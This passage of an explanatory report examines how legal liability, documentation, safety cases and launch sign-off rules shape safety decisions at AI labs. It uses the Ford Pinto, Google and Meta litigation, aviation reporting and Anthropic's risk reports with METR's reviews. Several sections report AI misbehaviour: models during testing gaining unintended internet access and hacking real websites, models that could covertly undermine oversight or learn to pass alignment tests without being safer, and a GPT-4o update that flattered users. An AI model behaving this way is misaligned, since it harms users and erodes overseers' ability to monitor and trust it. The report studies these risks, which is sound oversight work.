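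None of the studies in this section interviewed or observed staff at a frontier AI lab, so they can't show how people there respond to documentation or monitoring. An embedded evaluator with access to a lab's chats and meetings could start with the comparison Meade made at the Federal Reserve, counting the objections staff raise in discussion and checking how many reach the sign-off. The evaluator could repeat the count after a new auditor gains access to the files. If staff then raised fewer objections but reported just as many worries in an anonymous survey, they would probably be withholding some of their doubts.

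## Does legal risk keep safety warnings out of writing?

People who keep their doubts out of a recorded discussion may be worried that an opposing lawyer will read them, a risk the Federal Reserve's members rarely had to consider. If a product injures someone, a warning that an employee wrote years earlier can become the strongest evidence against the company. The company can protect itself by fixing the problems its staff write down, or by discouraging staff from writing them down.

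### How an internal message reaches a court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. These include emails, chats, drafts and test logs, even if nobody meant to keep them. Companies can normally delete old messages on their own schedule, but once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, they must keep anything relevant. Their lawyers then tell staff to stop deleting, in a notice called a "litigation hold". If a company permanently loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, federal Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost messages were damaging, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

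Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential messages it exchanges with its lawyers to get legal advice. Suppose attackers use the model from the invented release to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the lab. The lab would have to hand over the researcher's chat message about the missing language tests if it still existed. If she had instead written to the lab's lawyer for legal advice, the lab could withhold the message. But the hospital's lawyers could still ask her under oath whether the testers had worked only in English, because privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion doesn't normally make it privileged, and a judge can set privilege aside if a client used legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

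### What the Ford documents showed

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

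Ford had a sign-off process that would be familiar to people in an AI lab. The engineers responsible for each component signed off to their supervisors, who signed off to their own superiors, and so on up to the vice-presidents. Crash-test results went up the same chain and showed that a collision at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank.

This helped Grimshaw's lawyers prove who had known about the danger. To win punitive damages, they had to show malice, which in California includes "conscious disregard" for others' safety. A company shows conscious disregard if it knows its conduct will probably injure people and deliberately fails to prevent it. A written warning can prove that the company knew, and a record of the decision that followed can prove that it deliberately failed to act.

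One report, exhibit 125, discussed at a product review meeting in April 1971, estimated the cost of meeting a proposed federal standard for fuel systems. It recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit the tanks of all Ford cars with a protective "flak suit" or bladder. Either part would have cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The court held that jurors could reasonably infer that managers had put off a cheap repair to increase profits. Ford maintained that the same report recommended spending $100 million on safety. The judges doubted this because the report gave that figure as the estimated cost of meeting the standards.

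The appeal judges had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the people who had won at trial, so their opinion is a one-sided guide to the facts. Gary Schwartz, a law professor who consulted the trial record for *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), pointed out that the opinion never mentions Ford's main defence. Ford argued that the other car was travelling at more than 50 miles per hour, and the plaintiffs themselves held that even a state-of-the-art fuel system would have failed at that speed.

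The most famous Ford document is a table from a company memo, which Mother Jones reproduced in 1977 as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*. The table compares the cost of a safety change, $11 on each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. With each life valued at $200,000, the benefit came to $49.5 million and the cost to $137 million.

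According to its heading, the table concerned rollover tests, not rear-end collisions, and Schwartz concluded that it can't show how Ford made its design decisions. He still found it plausible that Ford had rejected improvements costing about $9 per car mainly because of the expense, knowing that this made deaths more likely. Many people have nonetheless taken the table as proof that Ford put a price on its customers' lives when it designed the Pinto, and this version has survived even among scholars. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun writes that Ford used a benefit-cost analysis to reject an $11 change to each Pinto. A lab that writes down a careful calculation can't count on later readers to check what it was about.

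Keeping warnings out of writing wouldn't have fully protected Ford, however. Harley Copp, who had been in charge of its crash tests, testified that top managers knew about both the danger and the cheap repairs. He also told the jury, from memory alone, about conversations years earlier, the first in 1968 or 1969, in which two engineers complained that managers refused design changes that cost money.

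### How jurors react to a risk analysis

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors penalize a company for having studied a risk. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done this analysis, even if it had followed the methods that government agencies use. Companies that placed a higher value on human life received larger penalties, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point for the award.

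Viscusi sees the same reaction in real trials. In one, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for new tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle, but thought the risk was too small to justify it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's death, when they should compare the total cost with the number of deaths the change would have prevented.

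Viscusi's participants answered a survey individually, whereas deliberation in a real jury might change some members' minds. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) also found that the size of awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he reports that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors did.

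It is also debatable whether jurors are wrong to react this way. A company that knows of a danger and accepts it seems more blameworthy than one that never noticed. But if courts are harsher on companies that look for dangers than on those that don't, companies have a reason not to look.

### Does documentation raise or lower liability?

Two papers from 2025 apply these concerns to AI and reach different conclusions. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that companies will tend to suppress written evidence of danger unless the law requires them to produce it. As evidence, they cite the Grimshaw case and a 2016 guide from FindLaw, a legal information website, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design liability may later implicate the company.

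These sources show that companies have a motive to keep warnings out of writing and that lawyers advise them to do so, but not how often companies follow that advice or how many warnings go unwritten as a result.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers liability for responsible developers. Its best argument comes from a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for not carrying a working radio, although few tugs had one. Courts can thus require reasonable care even where a whole industry does less. The paper argues that a court could treat the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework as a measure of reasonable care. The framework asks developers to document how they manage risk, so a lab without such documents might look negligent.

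Their other evidence comes from older industries and fits less well. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability, but this is expert opinion, not a comparison of what operators paid. They also point to the legal cap on damages for US nuclear accidents, but a statute sets that cap, so it doesn't show that documents alone protect anyone. Their healthcare example may even support the other side. They note that patients often can't prove whether a doctor or an AI system caused an injury, so a developer may be safer from liability if it keeps few records.

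Both papers could be right about different companies, because a warning is much more damaging if nobody acted on it. Suppose each unfixed flaw has a 4% chance of causing harm. When staff only mention flaws aloud, the lab fixes 20% of them and pays 100 units of compensation if an unfixed one causes harm. When staff write flaws down, the lab fixes more but pays 300 units if an unfixed one causes harm, because a jury adds punitive damages.

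| How staff raise a flaw | Share the lab fixes | Chance of harm per flaw | Expected payment per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloud | 20% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| In writing | 60% | 1.6% | 4.8 |
| In writing | 80% | 0.8% | 2.4 |

In the second row, putting warnings in writing halves the chance of harm but raises the lab's costs by 50%. With these invented numbers, written warnings save the lab money only if it fixes more than about 73% of the flaws. Labs that expect to ignore many warnings would therefore have the strongest financial reason to keep them out of writing, even though outsiders would gain the most from reading those labs' warnings.

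### Google's deleted chats

Google, which develops the Gemini models, has had to explain in court why it deleted employees' chats, though the lawsuits were about competition, not AI safety. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case over Google's search business, employees could turn a chat's "history" on or off. Google generally kept chats with history on for between 30 days and 18 months, and deleted those with history off after 24 hours. It continued to delete history-off chats until February 2023, more than two years after the department had sued.

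In a separate case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that the company had failed in its duty to preserve evidence. Google had left almost 360 employees to decide for themselves which chats to keep, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Violated Order to Save Evidence, Antitrust Judge Says* (2023). Donato also found that Google had intended to keep the lost chats out of the litigation, Fox Business reported in *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that Google was free to choose any retention period it liked, and that the problem was what it did after the lawsuits began.

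Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps and that the law didn't demand perfection. In filings excerpted in Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, it said the plaintiffs had not shown that they were worse off, since they already had a huge collection of emails, contracts and strategy documents. In a later brief, the U.S. Department of Justice said Google had also decided that chats with the history off were less likely to be substantive, and called that reasoning unacceptable.

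In a July 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described trial evidence of a widespread understanding among Google employees that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation. It also said that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege to keep communications secret. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta declined to sanction the company in the search case, but warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so at its own peril.

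This is much stronger evidence than a lawyer's guide because a court examined what employees at a company that builds frontier AI did. But those employees were worried about competition law, and safety researchers may behave differently. No one can tell how many of the deleted chats contained something important.

In the hypothetical release, the lab could lawfully let the researcher's message about languages disappear after a day if it didn't expect a lawsuit and no other rule required keeping the message. A duty to preserve evidence would arise after the break-in at the hospital, but the message would already be gone.

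### Meta's lawyers and research on children

Meta also develops large AI models, and the allegations against it are closer to safety, though they concern social media and virtual reality. In September 2025, current and former employees gave the US Congress documents about the company's research on children using its virtual-reality products. They alleged that after a leak of research in 2021, Meta had encouraged researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive studies so that privilege would cover their communications, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. One former researcher testified that managers had ordered the deletion of evidence that adults had sexually propositioned a child.

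Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few selected examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court considered similar claims in the District's lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' use of its social networks. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to block or change research findings to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications, because the exception for crime or fraud applied. That exception requires only preliminary evidence, so the ruling did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. Meta described the messages as routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

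Lawyers can have good reasons to edit a research report. A researcher who calls a practice "illegal" may be wrong about the law, and overstated findings can mislead managers as well as jurors. An auditor could compare drafts to see whether lawyers had corrected a legal conclusion or removed a finding. Lawyers at a frontier lab might change "the filter is negligent" to "the filter stopped 59 of 60 attacks" without losing any safety information. If they also removed the fact that all 60 attacks were in English, later readers wouldn't know that the test didn't cover other languages.

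### Can the law make warnings safer to write?

Casper and colleagues want governments to require developers to document their risk assessments and safeguards. A company could then get into trouble for having no record, which would reduce the advantage of not writing risks down. They also suggest letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers, so that a lab with unusually little documentation would stand out. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had such a rule in February 2025.

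Ford's files give this idea some support, since proposed federal rules prompted the company to write exhibit 125. The same regulatory process led to a September 1970 report, which said that meeting the proposed standard would probably require moving fuel tanks to a protected position. Without the proposals, Ford might never have written these points down.

But a duty to keep records doesn't guarantee honest ones. Google already had a legal duty to preserve its chats when employees let them disappear. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance coexisting with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A required form also captures dissent only if people are asked to record it there, and the state laws described earlier mostly don't require that.

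*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) proposes the opposite approach of giving companies legal protection for their product risk analyses. It attributes one company's failure to think systematically about safety to the courts' hostility. Protection would make it less risky to write an honest analysis, but if it kept these documents out of court altogether, plaintiffs like Grimshaw would find it harder to prove what a company knew. A narrower rule could let jurors see the analysis but tell them not to punish a company just for having made one. This may not work, since mock jurors in Viscusi's 2002 experiments did not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

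Whistleblower protection helps when a warning exists but the company won't disclose it. Copp said Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out about safety, while Ford blamed his absences and unsatisfactory work. A law against retaliation, like the one California now has for AI developers, gives someone in his position a claim if Copp's account is true. It does less for colleagues who never risked speaking up, and a whistleblower without documents may be hard to believe.

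### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but their warning had not reached the pilots who crashed. The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting to it.

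The system works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. It removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database.
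4. The FAA may not use the report to take action against the person who filed it.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person meets certain conditions.

To qualify for the waiver, the person must have filed a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years.

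People have filed more than two million reports with NASA, which uses them to send out safety alerts. This shows that protection can persuade people to write down mistakes they might otherwise keep secret. US flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the reports don't show how many accidents the protection has prevented. They also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report, and some probably file mainly to protect their licences.

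An AI version might let the researcher in the invented release send her concern about languages to an outside body, which could then alert other labs. It would do little for the head of safety, because he accepted the gap in testing deliberately and the aviation waiver covers only unintentional violations. The waiver also binds only the regulator, so it doesn't protect against private lawsuits, which are a company's main reason to keep warnings out of writing.

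Anonymity would also be harder to protect. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, so colleagues might recognise the author of a report from the flaw it describes. AI researchers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so they most need protection from their employers.

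## Do safety cases test a safety claim or defend it?

Even if staff write down every warning, someone has to weigh the warnings against the evidence that a model is safe. AI labs do this mainly in the safety case, whose writers start with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and then look for support. Engineers in older industries have argued for years about whether this makes safety cases one-sided. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes long risk reports that work much like safety cases, and outside reviewers have checked parts of them.

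### What a safety case contains

A safety case for the invented release could fit on one page.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Launching the model with its filter will not give attackers useful help with breaking into hospital networks. |
| Argument | The filter stops nearly every attempt, and the staff who monitor the live model catch the rest in time. |
| Evidence | When the testers repeated their 60 attacks, one succeeded. In a drill, staff spotted nine of ten planted attacks within an hour. |
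| Assumptions | Real attackers behave like the testers. The filter works in other languages. Attacks that get past the filter are no harder for staff to spot. |
| Findings that would defeat it | More than three of 60 new attacks succeed in any major language, or staff miss most of the attacks that get past the filter. |

The evidence is weaker than it looks. A filter that let through 8% of attacks would still have about a 4% chance of doing this well in 60 attempts. The engineers also built the filter after seeing these attacks, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop new ones.

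Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, as a real break-in using the model would. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as would the discovery that the testers had accidentally used an older version of the filter. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound. The researcher's objection about languages is undercutting, because the filter did stop 59 of 60 attacks, but all 60 were in English. Reviewers can easily miss such a problem if they only check whether each statement in the file is true.

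### Before or after the decision

The experiments on commitment suggest that the quality of a safety case depends on when the team writes it and for whom. If the team drafts it before anyone has promised a launch, for sceptical readers whose views it can't guess, it has a reason to look for defeaters itself. If it drafts the case in the last week, for a head of safety who has already told the chief executive that the model is ready, it is more likely to collect reasons for launching. The dilution experiments suggest that weak evidence could also make a bad test result seem less important, even if nobody includes it for that purpose.

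These are predictions, since none of those experiments involved safety cases. They are also hard to check from a finished document, because both teams could cite the same tests and write at the same length. Earlier drafts would be more useful, because a team testing its claim should sometimes have to narrow it, perhaps to cover only an English-language launch, while a team defending its claim will tend to add evidence and leave the claim unchanged.

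### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

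The Nimrod had already flown for about thirty years when work on its safety case began. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it properly.

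This supports part of the prediction. Everyone involved knew which conclusion the customer expected, and Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general tended to be written to argue that equipment was safe, rather than to find out what could make it unsafe. But defensive bolstering takes effort, and he mostly described people who had put in too little. Carelessness may be at least as dangerous as stubbornness when everyone already knows the answer.

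The inquiry can't show how often safety cases fail, because Haddon-Cave examined this one after an aircraft was lost, and governments don't hold inquiries when a safety case helps people catch a fault in time. He wanted the armed forces to continue using safety cases, but to call them "risk cases", keep them short and write them in-house instead of leaving them to contractors. His complaints about length and obscure language are consistent with the dilution experiments, although he didn't test whether shorter cases lead to better decisions.

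### Would counterarguments help?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous results in its favour, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

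Supporters of safety cases reply that writers can test a claim within the case. Goodenough and colleagues ask writers to list every defeater (a reason to doubt the claim) they can think of, then eliminate as many as they can. If a team lists eight and eliminates six, it reports its confidence as six out of eight, and readers can see which two remain. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby similarly want writers to record the doubts they investigated and how they resolved them.

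A team could still use this format to defend its claim by listing trivial doubts that are easy to eliminate, which would improve the score without making the model safer. The score also doesn't fall for dangers that nobody thought of. In the invented release, the head of safety could have reported eight out of eight if nobody had mentioned languages.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned teams to write safety cases with or without counterarguments and compared what they missed. The closest controlled evidence comes from simpler tasks. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to answer two-option quiz questions and say how confident they were. Having some people first write down a reason against their answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but having others write down a supporting reason did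 not help.

The participants wrote their reasons after choosing an answer, so looking for counterarguments in a safety case may still help once a team has a view. However, the participants had no launch date to protect and had not promised anyone that their answer was right.

Asking for too many counterarguments can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. People asked for ten struggled, and came to see the real outcome as more inevitable. Similarly, a form with space for twenty defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) could make a safety team more confident, because the team might take its difficulty filling the form as a sign that little could go wrong.

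It may also matter who writes the counterarguments. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people came up with more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone play devil's advocate. On this evidence, a lab would do better to ask the researcher who raised the language problem to write that part of the case than to assign it to a colleague who supports the launch. She would need some protection because her name would be on the objection.

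### Who writes and checks Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report as a trial in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The report named its four main authors and two internal reviewers. Anthropic published the internal review alongside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had seen drafts of the report, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. Critics could therefore influence the text before publication, although the models were already in use.

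In February 2026, Anthropic published the first risk report required by the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions of the policy left the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, is now the responsible scaling officer. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The AI commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the next report when it came out in August. METR later reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

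The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By then Anthropic had already launched one of the two most capable models covered, Mythos 5, and was keeping the other, Model 2, for internal use. Anthropic says it carries out a separate review before staff start using a model, but the August report came too late to inform the decision to launch Mythos 5. Its writers also know that a verdict of high risk would embarrass colleagues who approved the models. The commitment experiments predict that people in this position will bolster the earlier decision, finding reasons to justify it.

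### The argument in the August report

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems might deliberately tamper with them, for instance by altering safety research results. It is organised like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, many of which have their own supporting claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs the company would notice.

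Anthropic acknowledges in the report, Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. The company has not seen certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed them.

Suppose a lab has three separate arguments for the safety of a model, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three also rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high. Adding a fourth argument that relied on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

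Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour as reliably as it believes. During the company's own tests, he writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The late discovery is an undercutting defeater because it makes the absence of warnings less reassuring without showing that the models have dangerous hidden abilities.

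Anthropic does list ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes or may recognise tests more often. Its earlier report on a model called Mythos Preview included a section on observations that could change its assessment, which is close to what supporters of defeaters recommend. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but doesn't change its conclusions.

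Anthropic also showed signs of doing more than defending itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. Mowshowitz criticises the argument at length but credits the company with disclosing much that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

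Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it had raised the rating to "low" because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is cautious, and sensible if the writers distrust their own argument, but it means the published argument doesn't fully explain the published rating. To check the rating, a reader would need to know why the company's doubts justified "low" and not something higher.

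Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and chat channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily blacked out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note about the model's conflict of interest, The Next Web reports. This kind of check can catch gaps between what staff write to each other and what the company publishes. It is much weaker evidence on misalignment itself, because a model with strong covert capabilities could also write a misleading review. Still, according to Mowshowitz, the review included the concern that training may have taught models to do well on Anthropic's alignment tests without making them safer in general.

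### METR agreed with the ratings but not the arguments

METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR found the company's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including results from its own tests.

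Much of Anthropic's case had rested on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the small sample and how the company framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This could have been an honest slip, and leaving the answer out would not have changed much. But the mistake favoured the company's conclusion, and it took an outside reader to report it publicly.

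METR reached a similar verdict on the August report's misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

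This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it becomes less safe as its capabilities improve, unless the safeguards improve too. A regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic's rating might assume that the same safeguards would be enough for the next model, but METR's reasons suggest they wouldn't be.

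The review was also a limited test. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, used only the internal version of the report, and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not remove anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's agreement is therefore some evidence that the risk was low, but it would be stronger evidence if a high risk would probably have led METR to disagree.

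In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that reviewers are being asked to verify AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI while those claims are still too general for anyone to clearly confirm or disprove. She wants outside researchers to spend less time checking structured safety cases and more time producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

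Her criticism applies to a rating such as "low", because readers can't tell which observation would prove it wrong. But a vague claim is also a reason to improve the safety case. In the invented release, the team said in advance that more than three successes in 60 new attacks would defeat its claim, so anyone who ran the test could find out whether the team was wrong.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research was easier to check because it included a number. The company worried that AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI so much that people could not manage the risks. Its warning threshold was progress at twice the pace seen before AI began to speed up research, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

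The public and private versions of the report differed in how close they put the company to the threshold. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

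On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported the overall rating, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold, and said that the August report had understated the acceleration.

The difference in wording resembles defensive bolstering, since the public version gave the company's conclusion but left out its most important doubt. Anthropic may also have thought that the private passage would reveal too much to competitors, and its central estimate really was below two. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered most without seeing the drafts and the reasons for each change. Whatever the motive, the public version gave readers a less accurate picture of the company's uncertainty.

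METR's own estimate was uncertain as well. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Given that uncertainty, a company free to choose between "just under two" and "about two" can easily choose the one that keeps it below its threshold. Anthropic could have reduced this temptation by deciding in advance how probable a doubling had to be before it would treat the threshold as crossed.

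On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic therefore did not accept METR's suggestion that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

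The order of events doesn't show that the review changed Anthropic's mind. The company had privately considered a doubling plausible in August, and by November it had three more months of evidence. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to describe its risks carefully. Still, METR could have influenced the company before 5 November, because Anthropic had the right to redact the review and so knew its findings before the public did. Dated drafts of the company's decision could show whether, before learning those findings, it already planned to announce that it had met the threshold.

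## Do recorded sign-offs lead to better launch decisions?

A safety case can only improve a launch decision if somebody with the power to delay the launch takes it seriously. The largest labs have published rules on who has that power. No published study compares launches with and without a recorded sign-off, so most of the evidence comes from these rules, OpenAI's detailed account of one bad release, and people who have worked at OpenAI.

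### Who approves a dangerous model

The table compares the rules that three labs published in 2025. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026 with the policy that requires regular risk reports.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Staff who write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Staff who write the safety case |
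| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | An "appropriate" company body, such as its AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board | No separate veto, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before the company goes ahead | Not specified |
| What happens to dissent | The company documents the group's reasoning, with no explicit rule on individual objections | Internal feedback goes to the board and the trust with the decision | Not specified |

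Anthropic's 2025 rule came closest to preserving dissent, because the directors would see what colleagues had said about the report, but it didn't require anyone to answer an objection. An outsider could work out who was responsible for a launch at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's rules named a council.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group, and the framework lets the chief executive decide without waiting for their advice. The advisers can therefore often guess what the person they answer to wants to hear. The experiments on known audiences suggest that their advice will shift towards the chief executive's view, and a written account of their reasoning might not reveal the shift.

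The rules also depend on the staff who gather the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The published chain of approval would look the same whether or not the team still existed.

All three documents deal with severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Most launch decisions concern less severe risks, and the best-documented bad decision fell outside these rules.

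### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

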